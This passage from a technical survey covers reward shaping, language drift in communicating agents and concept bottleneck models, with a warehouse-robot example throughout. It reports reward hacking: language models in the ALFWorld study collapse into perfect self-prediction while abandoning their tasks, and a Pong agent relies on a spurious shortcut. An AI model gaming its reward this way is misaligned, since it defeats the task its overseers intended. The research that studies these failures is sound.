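where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. The proof rests on cancellation. Over a trip through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless task with a bounded potential, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the task ends, the designer can give the final state a potential of zero. In both cases, every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, Φ(s₀). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the original reward, may make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the task.

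For the robot, Φ could be 1 in the well-lit corridor and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 1, the robot would gain a point on entering the corridor and lose it on leaving, and route B would still be worth 9.

The guarantee requires a task that either goes on forever or ends in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). It also requires the potential to depend only on the state. But whether a label is correct depends on the word the robot prints, and printing a word is an action. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), if the potential also depends on the action, the learned value of each action a is too low by Φ(s, a), and the agent has to add that amount back before choosing. For a labelling robot, adding it back would remove the advantage that the shaping had given to the correct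 word.

Shaping can help an agent learn its task sooner, but no choice of potential lets it provide a lasting reward for correct labels. As long as the words don't affect deliveries, a robot that labels everything correctly and one that always prints "battery low" earn the same task reward for the same movements. A method that preserves the order of all policies must leave these two tied.

A designer could instead start with an ordinary bonus for correct labels and reduce it to zero by the end of training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an algorithm that does this with shaping rewards in general. The final objective is then the task alone, but correct labels no longer earn a reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also points out that the classical guarantee is for fixed potentials, whereas in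 current systems the guiding signal often changes as the agent learns.

### Teaching a sender the names of things

Alternating between a game and a labeling task also keeps labels out of the game's reward. Lazaridou and colleagues did this to make the symbols in their referential game readable to people. At each turn, the sender was equally likely to play the game or classify a photograph under one of 100 conventional object names. Both tasks used the same layer to turn photographs into vectors. The researchers hoped the sender would use the names it had learned as its symbols in the game, although the game did not reward this.

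The labelling exercise did not harm communication, which was still perfect after 10,000 training rounds, about half of them spent on the game. With labels, the sender used 88 symbols, compared with 38 for the same kind of sender without labels. Purity rose from 41% to 70%, or from 23 to 37 percentage points above chance.

Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that purity is not a valid measure of interpretability because it assumes the human way of categorizing pictures. They also suspect that pushing agents towards human categories could make them communicate less well. The perfect scores are evidence against that suspicion, at least in this game. Lazaridou and colleagues also report a more direct measure than purity. In the 632 test pairs where the target had one of the 100 names, the sender produced exactly that name 47% of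 the time, compared with 1% expected by chance.

In the other 53% of cases, the sender used an unconventional symbol, and the receiver almost always found the right picture anyway because it had learned the sender's habits along with the names. Nothing in the payoff discouraged this. An actual reward term for correct labels would have lowered the payoff each time the sender used such a symbol.

Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether people could understand the sender when it had no suitable word. They kept the labelling exercise but played the game with pictures from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs whose parts people had described in their own words. The sender now used all 100 symbols. The researchers sampled up to three pairs of pictures for each symbol, 298 in total, and replaced the symbol with its English name. People's descriptions included one of the 100 names in only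 25 of the pairs. For each pair, ten participants saw both pictures and the word, and picked the picture that seemed more closely related to the word. They chose the sender's target 68% of the time.

Guessing would have given 50%, so the words helped only a little. The test also somewhat favoured the sender, because the researchers included only pairs that the receiver network had got right.

In one pair, the target showed the sea, and the sender's word was "dolphin". All ten participants chose the sea. The sender's word for a patch of land was "fence", and eight of the ten chose the land. Lazaridou and colleagues compare this to metonymy, in which people refer to a thing by the name of something associated with it.

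The example shows that a word can help someone choose the right picture without describing it. "Dolphin" can direct someone to a stretch of sea if the other picture has less to do with dolphins, but it would have been useless if both pictures had shown the sea. The participants' success therefore doesn't show that the sender's representation encoded a dolphin, or that "dolphin" had its dictionary meaning in the sender's code. In the warehouse, a robot might print "glassware" for a crate of eggs. The foreman would correctly fetch padding, but the label would mislead him if he looked for the crate among the glasses.

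### Reward against loss

Recent work on labelled agents has mostly used auxiliary losses, and the gains depend on how hard the task is. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* compared agents with and without its template of labels on 60 grid-world tasks, each from ten random starting points. The agents saw only a small area around themselves, had to discover the goal, and received a reward only on reaching it. Both kinds of agent solved the easiest tasks and failed the hardest ones, but the labelled agents did better on all the tasks of medium difficulty and on 40% of the next harder group. On one medium task, labels for the goal and subgoal alone gave poor results, while labels for position and the last action worked about as well as the full template.

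*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks where the agent must track a hidden state, such as whether a count is odd or even. An auxiliary loss for predicting the true state barely helped on simple tasks, because the agent had already learned from the reward to track it. The loss helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker learning algorithm.

Neither study added a reward for predicting the same labels correctly. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* did use reward to teach object properties, by giving an agent a word such as "blue" and rewarding it for choosing a blue object. This worked less well than training the agent to predict explanations, but the two tasks also differed in ways other than how the labels were used in training.

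*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the strongest controlled comparison. Wang trained Qwen3 language models to play ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At each step, the model wrote a short prediction of what it would observe next, such as its location and the state of a container, and a program checked the prediction. Wang used the prediction either as a reward or as an auxiliary loss and kept the rest of the training the same. These labels describe the next observation, not the model's hidden state. There seems to be no controlled comparison for labels of an agent's own representations.

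The added reward was λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁), where Φ is the prediction score, a number between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.1. Over a whole game, these additions can't total more than 0.1. Ng's theorem doesn't apply, even though the formula resembles potential-based shaping, because Φ scores the model's own predictions and so depends on its policy. The table gives the share of 140 test games that the 4-billion-parameter model won. Each figure in the last two columns comes from one random starting point, and the normalisation in the first column is explained below.

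| Training | Normalisation | First start | Other starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | standard | 42.9% | 40.7%, 48.6% |
| Prediction as reward | standard | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Prediction as auxiliary loss | standard | 68.6% | 57.9%, 52.1% |
| Shuffled predictions as auxiliary loss | standard | 81.4% | 67.9% |
| Random words as auxiliary loss | standard | 87.1% | – |
| Task reward only | no division | 57.9% | – |
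| Prediction as reward | no division | 52.9% | – |

Much like the robot parked in front of the wall, the models with the prediction reward came to predict perfectly but stopped completing tasks, and they used all 50 steps of every game. Wang's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the model collapsed each time. A small λ did not prevent collapse because the training algorithm, GRPO, normalises rewards within each group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail, and their prediction rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. Their normalised scores are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. If λ is ten times smaller, the rewards and their standard deviation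 both shrink tenfold, and the scores stay the same. Lowering λ therefore doesn't reduce the influence of the prediction reward when every attempt fails.

Removing the division by the group's standard deviation prevented the collapse (bottom rows of the table), but the prediction reward still did not improve on the task reward alone. Three other algorithms that don't use this division also avoided the collapse. The contrast between 0.7% and 68.6% therefore comes mostly from combining this reward with this algorithm, and is weaker evidence about rewards for labels in general. A fairer comparison would also test the auxiliary loss without the division, but Wang did not run that combination.

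Wang tried to remove the reward by reducing its weight, λ, to zero. The model still collapsed when λ fell gradually over the whole run, and the collapse had already begun when λ was about 0.07. Wang also tried a faster reduction that reached zero while the model was still improving, and that model ended with a success rate of about 40%.

The gain from the auxiliary loss depended little on whether the predictions were correct. Models that learned to reproduce shuffled predictions or random words did at least as well as those that learned the correct predictions. In contrast, *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* found that irrelevant explanations gave no benefit. The results may differ because those agents began without any language or knowledge of the task, while Wang's models had already learned a great deal from text. Whatever the reason, better task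 performance after training with labels is not evidence that the agent learned anything from the labels.

The auxiliary loss also became unreliable in a larger model, with 8 billion parameters. With correct predictions at full weight, two of three runs collapsed to zero, while the third reached 85%, compared with 45% without the loss. Halving the weight prevented the collapse for one of the two failed starting points. These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one family of models and ran many of the variants only once. The main comparison also omits the most direct remedy for the route problem, which is to reward only the words of the prediction. GRPO applied each step's score to the model's whole response, so the prediction reward always reinforced the action along with the prediction.

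## Keeping human meanings while agents train for reward

Teaching an agent the right words doesn't ensure that it will keep using them correctly. Suppose the warehouse robot has learned the foreman's labels, a second robot acts on them, and training then rewards the pair only for deliveries. The words can gradually lose their human meaning while deliveries improve, which is language drift. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three forms:

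- Structural drift: the output stops being grammatical. The robot transmits "aisle aisle blocked blocked blocked".
- Semantic drift: a word comes to refer to something else. The robot transmits "battery low" when its load is fragile, and the second robot brings padding.
- Pragmatic drift: the sentence is fluent and true, but only the partner draws the right conclusion from it. The robots use "aisle blocked" for the north aisle and "the aisle is blocked" for the south one. The foreman reads a true sentence and doesn't know where to go.

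### Why words drift

As in Lewis's signalling game, the task reward is the same for all codes that work equally well, so it gives agents no reason to keep a word's original meaning. This alone would not make two robots with a perfect code change it. But agents that learn words from human data make mistakes, and task training can correct a mistake by changing either the sender or the receiver. Suppose the sender sometimes transmits "battery low" when it is carrying glassware. The reward is the same whether training teaches the sender to transmit "load fragile" or teaches the receiver to bring padding whenever "battery low" comes from a robot with a box. Agents may also lose grammar, because a word such as "the" seldom changes what the partner does.

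The main remedies date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers tested them on networks far smaller than today's language models.

### Scoring the English and matching it to pictures

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift in a game played by two translation networks. One translates a French picture caption into English, and the other translates that English into German. Both had first learned translation from transcripts of talks. In the game, the first network's reward is log p(German | English), the log probability that the second network gives to the correct German caption, with no added reward for keeping the intermediate text in English.

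Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to this reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ log p(English) + β₂ log p(picture | English).

The middle term comes from a language model, which gives ordinary English a high probability. The last term comes from a network that matches captions to photographs. Unlike a label-prediction reward, neither term needs the correct English sentence for each case. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of a human translation. The language model in these rows was trained on encyclopedia articles and picture captions.

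| Training in the game | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second network only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with picture term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both, with language-model term | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both, with both terms | 24.8 | 28.1 |

With task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose. In 15 of the 35 test captions that called for "child", one version of the first network used "punk" instead, and the second network translated it correctly as the German "kind". Nothing in the training data linked "punk" to "child", so the new meaning arose during the game.

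The language-model term fixed most of the grammar. It had much less effect on meaning, because a sentence with a swapped word, such as "a punk sits on a rock", can still be good English. Some swapped words remained with this term alone, but Lee and colleagues saw none after they added the picture term. In their results, the choice of training text for the language model mattered more than the pictures. With a language model trained only on encyclopedia articles, the English score was 21.6. Adding pictures raised it to 23.7, while switching to a language model trained on captions raised it to 25.1 without any pictures.

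Neither term made the German worse. But a picture can anchor only the meanings of visible things, so it would do little for "battery low". Neither term depends on what the partner concludes from a sentence, so neither addresses pragmatic drift.

### Human examples before the game

Another remedy is to train on human examples as well as on the game, and the order matters. Suppose the foreman teaches the sender two of the three signals, A for "aisle blocked" and B for "battery low", and then leaves the robots to practise. They can succeed every time only if the sender uses C for "load fragile", so training on the task reward leads them to the correct third signal.

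Now suppose they practise first and settle on B for "aisle blocked", C for "battery low" and A for "load fragile". The foreman then corrects the first two to A and B. The sender uses A for both a blocked aisle and a fragile load, so the code no longer works.

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, found this pattern in a game with ten values of a single property. Networks that played first and studied examples afterwards developed incoherent codes and failed the task. In a larger game with six properties, Lowe and colleagues tested the play-first order under conditions chosen to favor it. They wrote 50 artificial languages with exactly the same structure as the target language, trained an agent to imitate speakers of all of them, and then taught it the target language from examples. That agent still needed about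 three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as an agent that learned from 50 speakers who had started with the examples.

Starting with human examples was not enough in a harder game, where a listener had to pick one of ten photographs from an English description. Agents trained on one block of examples and then one block of play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Each block of play usually lowered the agents' accuracy on human descriptions, and the next block of examples raised it again. Freezing the sender during play helped slightly. Lowe and colleagues note that the differences between schedules were small and might not carry over to other tasks.

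The examples directly preserve the human meanings of only the words they contain. If the examples omit one word, its meaning can be determined by elimination, but this doesn't work if they omit several. Semantic drift therefore remains possible where there are few examples.

### Choosing among sentences that are already English

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman separated knowing how to say something from knowing what to say. Their speaker sees two cartoon scenes of children called Mike and Jenny and must describe one so that a listener can pick it out. A captioning network, trained on human captions, proposes 20 sentences about the target. The speaker then scores each sentence s by

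p(target | s) × p(s | target picture).

The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the sentence s. The second is the probability the captioner gives to s. Task reward trains only the first factor. The captioner's weights stay frozen, so training can change which sentence the speaker chooses but not how the captioner uses English.

Lazaridou and colleagues compared this reranking method with others on 1,000 pairs of similar scenes, collecting 400 human judgments for each speaker. Random guessing would score 50%.

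| Speaker | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned from reward alone | 98% | 50% |
| Captioner without game training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a penalty for departing from the original captioner | 79% | 69% |
| Captioning and game trained together | 94% | 71% |
| Frozen captioner with reranking | 83% | 86% |

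The agents that did best with their own partner were useless to people. Retraining the captioner on reward made it work worse with people than the original captioner, even with a penalty similar to the one that keeps a verbalizer's descriptions readable. Only the reranking methods worked better with people than the original captioner.

Words can still lose their human meanings under reranking. A variant with a different scoring rule produced "the tent is in the tree" for a tent on the ground. Reranking also can't help if none of the 20 proposals distinguishes the two scenes.

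To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the captioner's proposals with captions that people had written for the target picture, so every available sentence was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of sentence, the trained listener picked the right picture 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When training also adjusted the networks that both agents used to process the pictures, the trained listener's accuracy rose to 96%, while human listeners' fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so people had to guess, but the trained listener picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents might have used the sentence to mean that Mike had a yellow hat, or that the target picture was darker.

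They also tried a frozen listener, already trained on human captions, so that the speaker and listener couldn't develop a private code together. With the variant that had misplaced the tent, this raised success with people from 81% to 86%, but the frozen listener succeeded 93% of the time. The remaining gap suggests that a speaker can learn the quirks of a frozen listener too. For the speaker trained on captioning and the game together, success with people fell slightly, from 71% to 68%.

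### Teachers and students

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, borrowed an idea from research on how human languages evolve. When each generation learns a language from limited exposure to the previous one, regular patterns survive better than oddities. Their method, applied to the translation game, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current networks, the "students", to make "teachers".
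2. Train the teachers on the task for 4,000 steps, during which their English may start to drift.
3. Have the French-to-English teacher translate captions, and train its student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
4. Train the student's German-speaking partner for 300 steps to work with the student's new English.

Because the imitation phase is short, the student picks up habits that recur across many sentences and misses most of the teacher's inventions. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, which fits this explanation.

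With task training alone, the English BLEU score fell from 29.4 to 14.5 while the German score rose from 15.7 to 27.1. Seeded iterated learning kept English at 29.4 and raised German to 28.3. Training on human examples and the game together did nearly as well, with 29.7 for English and 27.4 for German, but that balance depended on the weight given to the examples, because the English drifted when the weight was low and the German score improved less when it was high.

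Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare pairs of translations. When the judges could see the French, they preferred seeded iterated learning to the combined training 63% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The method preserves grammar better than meaning. A network that used the English captions to pick the right photograph from a set of 20 succeeded 21.9% of the time before game training and 21.7% after it. Meanings had not worsened, but there was no net correction of the original errors. Rare words still came out wrong, and a caption about a man climbing a rock wall became "a man that the datawall of the datad". Because the partner retrains in every round, nothing in the method prevents the agents from agreeing on private meanings for words.

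When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary task training, the English deteriorated quickly each time, so the cycle had not removed the cause of drift. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that the combined training can collapse late in a run and that seeded iterated learning fits human text less well. It proposes using both methods at once.

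### Language throughout training

In more recent systems, agents learn to act and to use human words at the same time, instead of starting from a finished language model. In *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024) wanted to combine the strengths of two kinds of agent. In their account, agents that develop their own code perform best, but people can't read their messages, while agents built on large language models write readable messages but perform less well.

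Their system, LangGround, first has language models play a text version of the task and write messages to each other. The researchers store each message with the observation and action that went with it. Smaller agents then learn the task by reinforcement learning and communicate in vectors. An auxiliary loss pulls each agent's vector c towards e, the embedding (a vector that represents the meaning of a text) of the stored message for the same situation:

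L = 1 − cos(c, e).

The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. A person reads a message by looking up the stored sentence whose embedding is closest to c. Li and colleagues report that training with this loss maintained task performance and made communication emerge sooner. They also report that the agents could work with teammates they had not trained with and communicate about situations missing from the stored examples.

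The design allows some pragmatic drift. The loss measures only direction, so the messages c and 3c translate into the same sentence, although a receiving agent may respond to them differently. Each agent also acts on the average of all the messages, whereas a person reads them one at a time. If one robot sends "aisle blocked" and another sends "battery low", the average may not correspond to any sentence.

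In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) make the agents exchange actual words. Each agent learns to describe what it sees through an auxiliary loss that compares its description with a correct one. A second loss teaches it to understand descriptions by moving each description's vector closer to the vector for the matching observations and away from the vectors for others. Both losses continue during task training, so the correct descriptions keep influencing the words the agents use.

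Toquebiau and colleagues tested the agents on five tasks. In two of them, the agents hunt moving prey. In the others, they gather coloured resources, stand on landmarks of the same colour, or find a landmark whose colour only the partner knows. They compared the language agents with four alternatives, using seven runs for each:

- agents that developed their own code of two numbers per message
- agents with a similar code and an extra loss for reconstructing their observations, an idea from *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021)
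- agents modelled on LangGround, with four numbers per message
- agents that could not communicate

The language agents ended with the best performance on all five tasks and learned faster on three. Their messages averaged 1.19 words. On the matching-landmarks task, they struggled early on, and agents using the plain emergent code nearly matched them by the end. The agents modelled on LangGround did no better on that task than agents without communication.

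### New partners and human messages

In the prey task, Toquebiau and colleagues also formed teams of four from agents that had trained in different runs, and played 25,000 episodes with each combination. Mixing lowered the performance of every kind of agent that communicated. The language agents' performance fell only moderately, less than that of agents with emergent codes, and they had the highest success rate in every combination. Some of this advantage exists because all the language agents had learned the same words from the same program, so a newcomer already knew the team's vocabulary. The result confirms that the runs had not drifted far apart, but it doesn't test partners who use words differently.

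The agents modelled on LangGround also got worse in mixed teams, about as much as agents using the plain emergent code. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results, but Toquebiau and colleagues tested their own version of the idea on different tasks.

Neither system provides much evidence about human partners. Toquebiau and colleagues inserted messages such as "prey north" by hand and measured how the agents' choices changed. The agents were generally more likely to move in the named direction. The effect was less clear for "west", because these agents already tended to go west without any message. So a person could influence the agents with words, but no people took part in the task.

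*Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue* (2026) describes simulated rescue agents that choose their subgoals with help from a language model. The agents adapted correctly to 70 to 72% of mission updates given in ordinary language, compared with about 50% for agents without the language model. These results are about instructions given to agents, so they don't show whether people can understand what the agents tell each other.

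### Whether human language beats an emergent code

Toquebiau and colleagues conclude that agents grounded in language outperform agents with emergent codes, but the tasks are simple, with vocabularies of at most eleven words. In the grid version of the prey task, the agents move on an 18-by-18 grid, see only a five-by-five area, and use six words: "prey", "center" and the four compass directions.

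A program with hand-written rules produced the correct descriptions, and its designers deliberately limited the language to things that matter for the task. An agent that learns to say "prey north" also learns that prey and directions are worth attending to. The agents with the two plainer emergent codes did not get this hint. The agents modelled on LangGround received the descriptions, but only as target vectors for their messages.

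The study's ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, suggest that learning the descriptions helped at least partly by teaching agents what to notice. Agents that learned the descriptions but never communicated did better than silent agents that had not learned them. Agents that received perfect messages from the program also did better if they had learned to produce descriptions themselves. Replacing the agents' own messages with the program's perfect ones made little difference, which suggests that the agents were using the words properly.

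The missing comparison is with an agent that learns the same descriptions but sends messages in its own code. If that agent did as well as the language agents, their advantage would come from the training data. If it did worse, the case for communicating in human words would be stronger.

Other work suggests that keeping messages readable to humans may reduce task performance. In the game of Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, agents did best with their own partners when their code was unconstrained. In *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe task performance, short messages and human readability as competing goals. Their agents compress observations into discrete symbols, and training aligns those symbols with human concepts using text from a language model. They report better results than earlier methods on all three goals,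 but they treat the balance between them as something the system has to keep adjusting.

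## Making the system decide through labelled concepts

In the training methods described so far, the label and the movement are separate outputs of the same network, so a label can be correct without affecting what the robot does. A concept bottleneck model makes the decision depend on the labels. It first converts its input into a short list of scores for named concepts, then decides using only those scores.

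### Overwriting a score

The decision has the form f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns the input x into scores, and the decision layer f turns the scores into an action or answer. Suppose the warehouse robot sets its speed, in metres per second, by the rule

speed = 2 − 1.5 × (score for "load fragile").

The robot picks up eggs in a plain carton, gives "load fragile" a score of 0.1 and sets off at 1.85 metres per second. The foreman knows what is in the carton and changes the score to 1. The robot then slows to 0.5 metres per second, because its decision layer has no other information about the load.

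Correcting a label doesn't change a system's decision if the decision doesn't depend on that label. In *Exploiting Language Instructions for Interpretable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Meer, Pirotta and Bruni (2020) trained an agent to visit coloured objects in a given order while a classifier named the agent's current target from its hidden state. This training made the hidden states easier to interpret. But changing "green ball" to "green box" in the classifier's output would not change the agent's movements, because they don't depend on that output.

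Models with a concept bottleneck existed by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the idea and compared three ways of training on examples annotated with both the concepts c and the right answer y:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to decide from the true concepts in the annotations. Only after training does f receive g's scores.
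- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores, including its mistakes.
- Joint: both learn together by minimising L = L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_concept(gⱼ(x), cⱼ), where j runs over the concepts.

Here λ sets how much the concept predictions count relative to the final answer. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network with one narrow layer, and nothing ties that layer to the concepts.

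### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-ray records on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, measured in grades.

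| Training | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unrestricted, answers only | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Unrestricted, concepts as auxiliary loss | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. On the birds, the joint model made 2.4 percentage points more errors than the network trained on answers alone. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it learned from the same concept annotations, and the joint model made 3.7 points more errors than that network.

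Koh and colleagues simulated corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the annotated ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten were correct, as expected, because its decision layer had learned from true concepts. Correcting a joint model with a very small λ made it slightly worse.

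Bird classification also improved, though a large gain took several corrections. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and the annotations gave every bird of a species the same attributes.

The bottleneck also made the models rely less on irrelevant cues. In another experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background during training and a different one in the test. The unrestricted network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

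### Two scores that both mean "fragile"

Most bottleneck models pass on each concept as a number between 0 and 1, called a soft concept. This number can encode information that isn't part of the concept's label. Suppose the robot gives "load fragile" a score of 0.61 for a light crate and 0.69 for a heavy one. Its display shows "load fragile" for both, because both scores are above 0.5. But heavy loads need a longer braking distance, and the decision layer can learn to brake earlier at 0.69 than at 0.61. The score then encodes the load's weight as well as its fragility, which is an example of concept leakage. If the foreman overwrites the score with 1, this erases the information about weight, and the robot may brake as if the crate were heavier than any it has carried.

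The concept loss does little to prevent this. Suppose the camera picture leaves a 65% chance that the load is fragile, whatever its weight. The average logarithmic loss is lowest, at 0.647, if the robot always gives a score of 0.65. Encoding the weight in the score, with 0.61 for light crates and 0.69 for heavy ones, raises the loss to only 0.651. In joint training with λ = 1, this code lowers the total loss if it reduces the task loss by more than about 0.004.

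Leakage can occur even if the concept predictor learns nothing about the task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect 4s and 5s among handwritten digits, but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct labels were always "no". They trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, which is all the true labels would have allowed. The scores varied with each image's distance from the first network's decision boundary, which was enough to distinguish many of the digits. For this reason, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) warns against interpreting a leaking score as the probability that the concept is present.

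Accuracy figures may not reveal leakage at all. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as a decision layer trained on true concepts, while the other fell 30 percentage points short. In another pair of equally accurate models, which differed only in λ, the gap was 67 points. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

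Parisini and colleagues measure leakage into a concept's score ĉ as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where I(ĉ; y) is the information the score gives about the right answer, I(c; y) is the information the true concept gives, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. For the robot, the measure is positive if the score predicts the right braking distance better than fragility itself does. Across eight datasets, its correlation with how badly models responded to corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

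Concept embedding models, which often match unrestricted networks in accuracy, are especially prone to leakage. They represent each concept by two vectors, such as one for "fragile" and one for "not fragile", and correcting the concept selects one of them. But the network computes both vectors from the input, so either can still carry information about the load's weight. Parisini and colleagues therefore treat a bad response to corrections as proof of leakage, but don't take a good response to rule it out.

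A low leakage score may only mean that a system's answers don't depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, training each one once. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so there was little reason for its concepts to carry extra information. Basu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the language model Steerling-8B, whose answers hardly depended on its layer of medical concepts.

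### What it costs to stop the leak

The most direct fix is to give the decision layer only yes-or-no answers, called hard concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a decision layer on the true concepts. To classify a new picture, they drew 200 sets of yes-or-no answers according to the predicted probabilities and averaged the resulting decisions. The table shows their results on the bird photographs. The middle column gives the share of pictures on which a model got all 112 attributes right.

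| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, attributes predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft model with λ = 0.01 almost never got a bird's full description right, yet it identified the species 82% of the time. Using hard concepts lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points compared with the best soft model. Havasi and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by predicting the attributes one after another, so that each prediction could use the earlier ones. A model that has already predicted "fur", for example, can then rule out "scales". By their figures, this made training take about five times as long on the birds and seven times as long on a set of hospital records.

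Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts prevent leakage completely. According to Parisini and colleagues, they can't leak if f and g are trained independently. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot of information about the data, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* also reports some leakage with binary values. The difference may come partly from how the decision layer is trained. If it learns from predicted concepts, it can exploit patterns in the mistakes, such as heavy crates being wrongly labelled "fragile". It can't learn these patterns if it sees only the true concepts during training.

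### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

In reinforcement learning, the bottleneck is part of the policy, so the agent's actions depend only on its concept scores. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) used this design for teams of agents. If two of them collide, an observer can check their scores to see which one misjudged its teammate's position.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for Atari video games. A SCoBot decides in three steps:

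1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations between objects, such as distance and speed.
3. A decision tree, a chain of simple comparisons, chooses the action. The tree is a simplified copy of a small neural network that learned the game by reinforcement learning.

In a skiing game, for instance, one agent turned right because it was more than 15 pixels from the left flag.

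In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the agent should follow the ball. The tree showed that the agent instead chose its moves mostly by the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's. This shortcut worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so the positions of that paddle and the ball had a correlation above 99%. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

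Ordinary deep networks trained on the same game collapsed in the same way. Their strategy had looked sensible because maps of the pixels that influenced their decisions highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. With the SCoBot, the researchers could remove the opponent from the list of objects and retrain the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The SCoBot's concepts had all been correct from the start, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the flaw.

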